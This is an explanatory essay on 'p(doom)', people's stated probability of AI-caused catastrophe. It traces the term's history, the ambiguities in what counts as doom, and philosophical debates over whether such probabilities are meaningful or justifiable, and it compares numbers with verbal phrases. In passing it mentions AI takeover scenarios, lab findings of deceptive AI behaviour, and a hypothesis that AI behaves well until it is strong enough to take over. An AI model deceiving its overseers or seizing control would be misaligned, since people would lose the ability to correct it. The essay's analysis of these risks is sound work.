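# Asking experts for a probability of doom or examining their reasoning: the epistemic arguments

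## What experts are asked when they are asked for a probability of doom

P(doom), pronounced "p doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) means the probability of X. AI safety researchers compare their figures in conversation, interviewers ask executives and scientists for theirs, and newspapers publish lists of the answers. Critics, many of whom take the danger very seriously, say that nobody can check the number or be sure what it refers to, and that listeners would learn more from the reasons behind it. Defenders answer that an expert who gives no number leaves others guessing what they believe and can hardly ever turn out to be wrong.

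The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, in which Tim Tyler, a programmer, asked why people kept overestimating it. His comment was not about AI in particular. He pointed out that the world had not ended in thousands of years, and he suspected that doom was simply good marketing. In 2010 he used the phrase again about the organisation now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he thought had a motive to exaggerate the risk because it was asking for donations to avert it. A LessWrong reader who later searched for other early uses found none until late 2021, when Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote the phrase in one of a series of dialogues that MIRI hosted. This was probably his exchange that November with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and the best-known pessimist about AI, which was published the following March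 as Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. It is unclear whether Shah coined the phrase independently or picked it up from colleagues.

The term came into wide use in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, began to warn publicly of catastrophe. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among members of the public who had only just discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction, at 10%, 20% and sometimes far more.

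The stated values cover almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists a dozen. The investor Marc Andreessen gives 0%, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gives less than 0.01%. Hinton gives 10–20%, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, 10–25%, and Bengio 20%. Yudkowsky gives more than 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.9%. Grey and Segerie warn that many of these people gave no time frame and that they mean different things by "doom". No choice of definition would reconcile LeCun with Yudkowsky, but differences in the question could explain the whole gap between figures in the middle of the list, which differ by a factor of two or so.

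### The terms

A p(doom) is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that someone who says 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of some set of past cases. Betting odds are the usual way to define a credence. A person has a 20% credence in rain tomorrow if they think 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise, which is odds of 4 to 1 against. This definition still gives a p(doom) its meaning, even though nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out at human extinction.

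Elicitation is the procedure for getting a person to express a credence and recording it. One method is to ask, "How likely is rain, from 0 to 100?" Another is to ask, "Would you pay 30 cents for the ticket? 20? 10?" The same person's answers to the two may imply different credences. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. For example, the chance of an empty beach might be 10% overall and 80% if it rains.

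Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that she expects to do best by stating what she really believes. The Brier score, for example, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If she believes 70% and says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100% it is 0.30, and if she says 50% it is 0.25. Measuring calibration and scoring forecasts both require outcomes, and there are none for extinction.

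### The events that go by the name of doom

The narrowest reading of "doom" is human extinction, though it is unclear whether near-extinction counts. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everybody but leave a few thousand people alive can honestly report a p(doom) close to zero. A wider reading is AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world. People might survive this, some of them comfortably. The widest reading is the loss of most of the value the future could have held, which also includes outcomes such as permanent dictatorship.

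The LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* complains that people conflate extinction with disempowerment. (To "taboo" a word on LessWrong is to forbid it, so that speakers have to say what they mean.) The two outcomes plausibly call for different countermeasures and should have different starting estimates, yet people discuss their "prior on P(doom)" as though there were only one thing to estimate. One commenter blames the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose concept of existential catastrophe covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Another notes that "the probability that we're doomed" can also mean the probability that catastrophe is already unavoidable, though hardly anyone intends that.

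The time span also varies. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, separates the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years from the chance that it does so within 80 to 200. By King's account, the podcast host Lex Fridman uses "p(doom)" to mean AI killing us at any point in the indefinite future. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported researchers acknowledging a non-zero chance that AI kills off humanity in the next decade. A person could consistently give a probability of 50% for the indefinite future and 1% for the next decade.

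The condition matters as much as the date. Many people give their p(doom) on the assumption that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Others give an overall probability, which includes the chance that nobody builds it. Suppose one person thinks AGI is 90% likely this century and that, given AGI, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Another thinks AGI is 20% likely and that, given AGI, the chance of catastrophe is 90%. Leaving aside catastrophes without AGI, both have an overall p(doom) of 18%, yet they would disagree about most questions in AI policy. If asked for the conditional probability, they would say 20% and 90%, and a listener might then overlook that they also disagree about how likely AGI is.

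People also differ over which causes to count. Some include only AI systems that act against human wishes, others add humans who use AI to make weapons, and a few include nuclear war and climate change as well. The same person can give two probabilities for the same event. In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% after allowing for the views of others. Forecasters would call the higher figure his inside view because it comes from his own model alone, but lists tend to print the lower one.

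### One person, several numbers

The best-documented case is that of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, who discussed the risk on the podcast *Bankless* in 2023. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* based the 50% chance in its headline on his remark that the odds of doom shortly after human-level AI might be "more up to a 50/50 chance". Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used another remark, that there was something like a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Both articles quote him accurately, but a reader who saw only the headlines would conclude that one was mistaken or that Christiano had changed his mind.

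In April 2023 he published a list that breaks the question into parts. He said he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. In the list, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's probability | What it consists of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those systems go on to build |
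| Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity's future irreversibly messed up within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

The components of Christiano's estimate add up. In half of the takeovers he imagines (11 points of the 22), most people survive. Most people are also still alive ten years on in more than half of his broadest "doom" (26 points of the 46, after subtracting the 20 in which most people die). A reader who takes the 46% as a probability of extinction therefore more than doubles Christiano's estimate of it.

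All his numbers assume that people will try to prevent a bad outcome. In reply to readers, he estimated that his 15% probability of a takeover by systems that humans build would rise to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent possibility. He also asked readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, since on different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66%.

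Even Christiano's careful wording leaves open whether "within ten years of powerful AI" assumes that somebody builds powerful AI or includes the chance that nobody does. The two readings give almost the same answer for someone who thinks powerful AI is nearly certain, but very different answers for a sceptic. Still, the list helped one reader, whose own figure for the broadest event was 80–90%. That reader had supposed that Christiano's figure was nearer 20% than 50%, and found that the two of them disagreed less than expected.

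Grey and Segerie's list gives Christiano's probability of doom as 46%, in the same column as Yudkowsky's and LeCun's. It could just as fairly have given 22% or 20%.

### The ambiguity objection

King concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should stop using the term "P(doom)" entirely, because it can refer to a dozen or so events with very different probabilities. Each event also has its own cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a person's view. For doom in the next decade, the crux may be whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can become AGI. For doom given AGI, it may be whether AGI quickly turns into superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. For doom given superintelligence, it is how hard it is to align such a system, or make it pursue the goals people intend. Two people who compare only their numbers can therefore argue at length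 about different questions.

One reply is that the ambiguity of "doom" is easy to fix. The person asking can define the event, and the person answering can say what they mean by it, such as "everyone dead within a generation of superintelligence". People often clarify other loose terms this way, and "I'm worried about AI" is no clearer about what the speaker expects to happen.

The reply is right about what is possible, since Christiano did it in a page, but it is weaker as a description of what happens. When someone says "I'm worried about AI", the listener can tell that something has been left out and naturally asks what. An answer of "40%" seems exact, so the listener assumes a particular event without noticing, and both people go away satisfied. A commenter on King's post illustrates the problem with an invented conversation. Alice and Bob both think AI will very likely disempower humanity,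 and neither worries much that it will kill everyone. Alice gives her p(doom) as 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob, who takes doom to mean extinction, asks why AIs would kill everybody, gives his own figure as 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is only 5% likely, when he thinks it is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. They agree about the facts and disagree about what would be tolerable, but after exchanging numbers they believe roughly the reverse. If they had used only vague words, one of them would probably have asked a follow-up question.

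Real cases are similar, though less clear-cut. Grey and Segerie report that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% over the next hundred years, but the question covered extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The survey defined its event, as the reply recommends, but others left out the definition when they repeated the result.

Ordinary words can also hide a misunderstanding. In the 2021 dialogue, Shah drafted a summary in which Yudkowsky considered a proposal to use narrow AI systems for better alignment research "plausible, but seems unlikely". Yudkowsky objected that it was "just not plausible", and a third participant had to ask whether he was rejecting the proposal or the summary. Two days later Shah explained that he had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had listed the idea among the more plausible miracles one could hope for. These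 were specialists going over a text line by line, in writing, and a rough percentage would have settled the matter at once. A number can therefore clear up confusion about how likely someone thinks an event is while hiding confusion about which event they mean.

The evidence that hidden ambiguity is common is anecdotal. King labels his post "complete speculation", informed by a great deal of arguing on Twitter. But the mechanism is believable, Christiano's headlines fit it, and a few words are enough to remove the ambiguity. The objection is strong against collecting and comparing bare figures, but weak against a number attached to a stated event. King does not extend it to such numbers. He favours explicit probabilities in general, and advises anyone talking to a person who understands probability to say exactly which class of future events they mean.

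His remaining complaints are about persuasion, so even a perfect definition would not resolve them. Most people find numerical probabilities odd in everyday talk, and they also find the claim that AI could kill everyone odd, so a speaker who combines the two makes both easy to dismiss. He also thinks that some people announce a high p(doom) to show which group they belong to, and that outsiders use "doomer" to dismiss the whole group. If he is right, some of the figures people give are not sincere estimates.

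### Collecting numbers and examining arguments

Collecting numbers means asking many people a question, recording the probabilities they give and combining them, perhaps into an average or a median. The result is compact, so a minister or a journalist can use it without following the technical dispute, and can see whether it has changed since last year. The competing practice, examining arguments, means asking one person, or two who disagree, why they expect what they expect, which steps lead to that conclusion, and which of those steps a critic would reject.

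The Shah–Yudkowsky dialogue is a fair example of examining experts' reasoning. Shah sets out Yudkowsky's case in four steps, and Yudkowsky corrects the wording of one. Shah had written that we should expect catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of AI plans. Yudkowsky prefers "by default" because he does not want to rule out other solutions. Shah then traces his relative optimism to three disagreements. One is his hope that partial measures, such as systems that state plans without carrying them out, will work for long enough to matter. He identifies a major crux as whether fairly narrow AI could do alignment research better than people can. A reader learns where the two men disagree, but not how likely either thinks catastrophe is.

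Few people on either side want only a probability or only the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky objects to exchanging p(doom)s, yet he appears in lists of them with a number. His objections go beyond ambiguity, and LessWrong readers debate them in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. Christiano published his numbers and told readers not to defer to them. Liron Shapira asks guests on his show *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), but he has also drawn up a "Doom Train" of eleven claims, beginning with "AGI isn't coming soon", and maintains that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. *My p(doom) is 17.42. Here's why*, which followed a live debate with Shapira, gives a number and discusses the eleven claims.

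One participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which forecasters and specialists tried to change each other's estimates, found it frustrating to argue over even a well-defined probability of doom. He learned from the experience that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century at all.

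## Whether an event without precedent can have a meaningful probability

Even if everyone agreed to discuss a single event, such as AI driving humanity extinct before 2100, some critics would refuse to put a probability on it because they think an event so unlike anything in the past does not have one. Others accept that people can attach numbers to it, but deny that anyone has good grounds for choosing 10% over 1% or 50%. Defenders of p(doom) have a strong answer to the first objection, but they have more trouble showing that anyone knows what the probability is.

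### Frequencies, beliefs and evidence

On the frequency account, the probability of an event is the share of cases in which it happens when the same kind of situation recurs many times. *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom) from the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that works on AI and philosophy, opens with an early example. In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone who doubted the figure could repeat the calculation, and the next year's records would show if it was badly off. Human extinction has never happened and can happen only once, so there are no cases to count, and a strict frequentist would say that it has no probability.

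A strict frequentist would also have to stop assigning probabilities to a human landing on Mars before 2050 or to the impeachment of a particular president. Scott Alexander defends such probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Everyone accepts, he points out, that the statement "humanity probably won't land on Mars before 2050" is meaningful. A space agency would want to know how unlikely the landing is. Reaching Pluto by 2050 is very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, but Pluto would take extraordinary luck and Andromeda would take new physics. Expressing such differences in words would soon require a dozen grades of "unlikely" and a way to make sure that listeners rank them alike. Percentages provide a hundred grades that everyone already knows how to rank. Someone who is happy with "very unlikely" but not with "5%"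 therefore accepts the idea of such probabilities and objects only to the precision.

The subjective account allows these numbers, including p(doom), because it treats probabilities as credences, which can differ from person to person. Some philosophers defend a third account, in which a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. In a murder investigation, the evidence might strongly support the claim that the butler did it, whatever the detective believes and even if the butler is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* names Timothy Williamson as a leading defender of this view. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued against an earlier version of it, saying that he could not perceive any such relations between evidence and claims, and that people who thought they perceived them disagreed about them.

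On the evidential account, a credence can be mistaken even if no outcome ever reveals the mistake. A detective who is 99% sure of the butler's guilt from a muddy shoe alone has made an error, even if the butler did it. People who give a p(doom) usually mean to report what the evidence supports, not just how worried they feel.

### The Dutch book argument

Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the best-known argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. There are three basic rules. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. Anything certain to be true has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly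 as follows:

1. If your credence in an event is 30%, you should regard 30 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens.
2. If your credences break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can put together a set of bets that you regard as fair one by one but that are certain to lose you money as a set.
3. Credences that expose you to a certain loss are irrational.
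4. So your credences should obey the rules of probability.

Suppose a football fan thinks City and United each have a 30% chance of winning the league, but that there is only a 50% chance that one of the two will win. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each team for 30 cents and buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays if either team wins. Each winning ticket pays a dollar. She has paid 60 cents and received 50. If City or United wins, she collects a dollar and owes it to the bookmaker, and if neither wins, no ticket pays, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens. He could not have done this if she had put the chance that one of the two would win at 60%. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955 that nobody can construct a Dutch book from a finite set of bets at prices that obey the rules of probability.

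Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and this requirement rules out some combinations of statements about doom. A person cannot coherently give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity this century and a 5% chance that humanity dies out this century from any cause. Nor can they say that AGI is 50% likely, that catastrophe is 20% likely if it arrives, and that the overall chance of a catastrophe caused by AGI is 30%, since half of 20% is 10%. But coherence does not favour any particular answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95% chance of doom is coherent if he gives a 5% chance that things go well, and someone who swaps the two figures is equally coherent. The Dutch book argument gives no reason to believe one of them over the other.

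Philosophers also dispute how much the argument establishes about coherence. An incoherent person can decline to bet. Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, pointed out that the football fan would be certain to gain 10 cents if the bookmaker took the opposite side of each bet, so a parallel "Czech book" argument would support incoherence. He also showed how to repair the original argument by assuming that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as exactly fair ones. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, raised the broader worry that the argument depends on connecting what people believe with what they prefer, and preferences are not clearly a matter of knowledge or evidence.

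A bet that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct can measure a person's credence in extinction only if she imagines being able to spend the dollar. This is a reason to treat the bet as a thought experiment, and hardly anyone in the dispute over p(doom) would object to that. They disagree about which coherent probability to hold and whether anyone can justify it, since few of them defend incoherent credences.

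### Risk, uncertainty and the reference class

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which he thought were different in kind. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because he can calculate the odds. Under uncertainty, the situation is too poorly understood for anyone to calculate them, even in principle. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them in the light of evidence, reply that a person can always state a degree of belief, so any situation can be given a number. Cosmos Institute accepts this reply only where later events correct the number. Otherwise, it argues, the Bayesian has made uncertainty look like risk without any of the checks that make estimates of risk trustworthy.

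Alexander would deny that a probability implies so much. He asks for the probability of heads in three cases. One coin is fair. Another is biased, but you do not know which way. The third "coin" may be a roulette wheel or a presidential election, and someone has secretly labelled half of the outcomes "heads". The answer is 50% each time, although you know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the mystery object. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that a listener who wants to know how much information it is based on should ask. We already treat ordinary words this way. "No" is the correct answer both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, though only the vaccine answer is supported by dozens of good studies.

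This is a fair account of what a credence is. Accepting it also means conceding most of what Knight's followers care about, since two people who both say 10% may differ enormously in how much they know, and a minister who hears only "10%" cannot tell which of them knows more.

Alexander goes further and says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. He is relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that people with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal probabilities. But the answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. Doom gets a half if the list is "doom" and "no doom", but two thirds if the list is extinction, permanent dictatorship and a good outcome, and the first two both count as doom. Someone completely ignorant has no reason to prefer either list, so critics of the principle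 say that such a person should give a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0 to 1, or none. This objection doesn't defeat Alexander's practical point, because nobody is completely ignorant about AI. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, and the world has lasted a very long time, so the estimate should start low. It should not start quite as low as a count of past inventions would suggest, because AI is more likely to destroy the world than a trivial invention such as a new nutcracker.

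How low the starting probability should be depends on which past cases a person counts, which is known as the reference class problem. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons is both a smoker and a marathon runner, and the two groups have different death rates. Hájek argued that the problem affects every account of probability, not only frequentism as philosophers used to think. In his words, "the reference class problem is your problem too". A person who calls her probability a credence must still decide whether the smoking or the running should guide it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also concludes that calling the probability a credence does not solve the problem, and that the hard part is working out which objective facts ought to constrain it. Human extinction caused by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, the loss of a species,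 or the first appearance of something more intelligent than people, and each description suggests a different starting probability.

If the reference class problem were enough to disqualify p(doom), it would also disqualify the smoker's risk of death and most forecasts. The smoker's doctor, however, sees many patients, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can keep the problem small across many individual predictions, even though they cannot solve it for any one person. Human extinction is different because nobody will make many predictions about it and see how they turn out.

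### Numbers that no outcome can refute

The central argument of *Not Even Wrong* is that a p(doom) tells us nothing about the world, because no outcome could show it to be wrong. If someone's p(doom) is 30% and AI goes well, they can say that the other 70% came up. If it goes badly, they can say they warned of it. By contrast, if an epidemiologist in early 2020 had put the fatality rate of COVID-19 infections at 10% instead of 1%, hospital data would soon have exposed the mistake. Cosmos Institute accepts that researchers have learned real things about AI, for example that AI systems can behave deceptively in laboratory conditions. But nobody has a tested model that leads from these findings to a chance of extinction. A person who stops worrying about deception and starts worrying about competition for resources can therefore move from 5% to 7.5% without any data to constrain the change.

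This conclusion is too strong. No single outcome can refute a probability between 0 and 1, including a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Cosmos Institute accepts the rain forecast, or a superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire, because the same person makes hundreds of forecasts that others can check. The lack of a comparable record for p(doom) is a good reason to doubt that the number is accurate, but it does not make the number meaningless.

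The essay is not entirely consistent on this. It compares a correct p(doom) to the philosopher Edmund Gettier's cases, in which someone has a true and justified belief but is right only by luck. A researcher's estimate, it says, could match the actual risk only by accident. But an estimate that can match an actual risk can also miss it, which makes it a claim about the world. The essay's advice that researchers test conjectures, such as whether training that removes a fault in one setting will carry over to others, also suggests that these estimates are meaningful. Anyone who would worry less after a good result has a credence that responds to evidence, even though no result would refute it outright.

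Alexander's own argument from forecasting records has the opposite weakness. He imagines that Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. The team is well calibrated, and other good forecasters would give a similar figure. The figure would rise and fall sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who added five points to it. He says a number with these properties is, for every practical purpose, the chance of impeachment, and anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. He then gives his own shmrobability of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

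The argument is convincing about impeachment, and it shows that a unique event can have a good probability. But most of what made the 17% for impeachment good is missing from the 20% for extinction. Nobody can check how often extinctions rated at 20% occur, good forecasters do not converge on a figure, and no trader will ever profit from it. The 20% should still move in the right direction when relevant news arrives. Cosmos Institute replies to the joke about shmrobability that people want the figure to be both a rough guide and a serious input to policy. It argues that they should stop multiplying the figure by the value of all future lives if it is only a rough guide, and hold it to the standards of other serious inputs if it is one. One can reasonably use a rough figure in a rough calculation, but not when the answer depends on the figure being right.

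### Three ways to justify an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the most careful case against these estimates. The two computer scientists do not deny that unique events have probabilities, and they largely agree with Alexander's essay. They object to governments acting on the estimates, though not to academics forecasting extinction or companies using the results. They think the estimates are extremely unreliable and that nobody has justified them, though this could change. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, you would ask for their evidence. A forecaster can try to justify a number to a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

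Induction means reasoning from past cases. It works very well for coin tosses and well enough for car insurance, where the choice of data might change an estimate by 20% or so. It is harder to apply to politics, but Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, argues that even a Greek exit from the euro belonged to several reference classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but consider human extinction from AI far more unusual than any event Tetlock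 considers.

Deduction means calculating the probability from a model of how the world works. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Outside fiction, the best example is the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Scientists have also used data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to estimate how large an impact would fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the estimates of frequency and size gives the probability of a catastrophe that no human has witnessed.

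Nobody has a comparable model for AI, because the unknowns concern technology and government instead of rocks in orbit. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then assuming how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and neither bears on whether people would lose control. A reader of their essay added that it is easy to say what the asteroid risk would be if humanity did nothing, but without human activity there would be no AI. Companies also try to make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons, so there is no natural "do nothing" baseline. Paul Christiano had a similar doubt when readers asked him for his probability of takeover if nobody tried to prevent it.

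The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting figures as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a good forecasting record on other questions doesn't carry over to extinction, so it is no reason to trust an estimate the forecaster cannot explain. They read the explanations that participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave for their estimates, and found no quantitative models of how likely a bad outcome was once powerful AI existed. In one scenario, AI accidentally killed everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. In another, AI left people alone because it preferred to look for resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no reason to trust it more when it comes from a forecaster.

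The weakness of this argument is that it considers each kind of justification separately, whereas actual judgements usually combine them, as the asteroid calculation does. An experienced doctor who meets an unfamiliar disease has no past cases of it and no complete theory, but her knowledge of similar infections and the body makes some of her guesses much better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that nobody can derive a p(doom) in a way that would compel a sceptic, but they have not shown that all estimates are equally good.

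### Evidence without precedent

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor had ever struck saw a body the size of the Moon heading straight for them. Physics would still justify near certainty that they were about to die. People who defend estimates of AI risk say that their reasoning is similar in kind, though less certain. They draw on what is known about algorithms, economics, and the behaviour of companies and governments. Arguments about doom also suggest that facts are relevant, since one person usually describes how some part of the world works and the other brings up facts that do not fit.

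The example shows that an event can have a probability without a precedent. But the inhabitants of the planet agree about gravity, while people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism that is supposed to cause the catastrophe. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. To update on evidence, a person multiplies the odds they previously gave a theory by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the theory is true than if it is false. Suppose Ruth is 90% confident in a theory on which AI ends in disaster, which is odds of 9 to 1, and Sam is 10% confident, which is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would take Ruth to 9,000 to 1 and Sam to about 111 to 1, so both would end up above 99%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 would leave them at 90% and 10%, however much of it they collected.

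Some critics who otherwise accept Bayesian reasoning believe that AI leaves people in this second position. They call a probability canonical if the available evidence would lead reasonable people who start from different theories to roughly the same figure. The risk from asteroids is canonical because ordinary observations of the sky bear directly on it. For AI, one theory is that systems behave well until they are strong enough to take over, and another is that companies and governments correct each fault as it appears. Both predict that nothing terrible has happened yet, so another quiet year favours neither. Some evidence may even widen the disagreement. If a new model finds a great many unknown flaws in software, Ruth may see a dangerous ability arriving early, while Sam sees a tool for repairing the flaws.

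The same critics see a problem with broad definitions of doom. If doom means that humanity permanently loses its potential, no finite stretch of history could confirm it, since people might recover the year after. Anyone classifying simulated futures as doomed or not has to choose a cutoff, and two people will choose different ones. Defining doom as extinction avoids most of this problem.

Whether p(doom) is canonical depends on whether rival theories of AI risk predict the same things, and they often do not. For example, they differ over whether deceptive behaviour should become more or less common as models improve, which researchers can check. The critics themselves suggest that opponents should agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether each of them would raise or lower their estimate if it occurred. So the theory does not prevent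 agreement, but the range of published figures, from less than 0.01% to 99.9%, strongly suggests that the evidence so far has not produced it.

### Who has to justify their number

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk. In a footnote, they acknowledge reasons why forecasters might also understate it, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out, arguing that the burden of evidence is asymmetric. Advocates of restrictive policies, such as limits on the open release of AI models, rely on high estimates, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's view a government must justify restricting people's freedom. They say low estimates would need the same scrutiny if someone in a "strange future world" used them to argue for restrictions.

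This is defensible as a principle about the use of state power, but it doesn't help us estimate the risk. If nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either, and "we cannot know" is no more a reason to expect safety than to expect disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes write as though it were a reason to expect safety. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". A reader reasonably asked why the policies should not also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high.

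The same reader noticed that the essay calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor defer their argument for this to a later essay. They could argue that comparing two policies does not require an absolute probability, just as people can know that seat belts save lives without knowing the chance of a crash. But people know this from counting deaths with and without seat belts. The claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely has no such data behind it and has to pass the same tests of induction and deduction that Narayanan and Kapoor apply to everyone else.

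The burden also falls on those who impose a risk, not only on people who want restrictions. A company that wants to run a nuclear power station has to show that a serious accident is unlikely, because its neighbours would share the harm if it were wrong. A company that builds an AI system which might kill people who never agreed to the risk also relies on a low estimate, whether or not it states one.

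## What explicit numbers add

Even if nobody can fully justify a p(doom), people still have to describe the danger somehow. The usual alternative is a word such as "unlikely" or "serious", which nobody can justify any better than a number. The fair comparison is therefore between stated probabilities and words like these. Some of the evidence comparing the two is very good, though most of it comes from intelligence work and climate science, not from AI.

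### What listeners hear

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellites "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had worked on the text. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled his questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, even though they had gone over the sentence together and believed they agreed about it.

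Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of probability. "Probably not" meant 20–40%, for example, and "almost certainly not" meant 2–12%. A p(doom) of 15% falls in the gap between them. Kent also noticed that such phrases work badly for dangers, because calling a disaster "improbable" sounds reassuring even if the speaker means that it has a 30% chance of happening. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the project gave language a bogus precision, and the chart never became official.

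People agree more closely on the meaning of some phrases than others. In a CIA survey of analysts and policy staff, about 80% of each group agreed to within ten percentage points on the odds that "unlikely" conveys, but only about half agreed that closely on "serious possibility". A misunderstanding can do harm even when the phrase sounds harmless. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

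The largest study of such misreadings concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each one was meant to convey. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. On average, the public took "very likely" to mean 62%, according to *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014).

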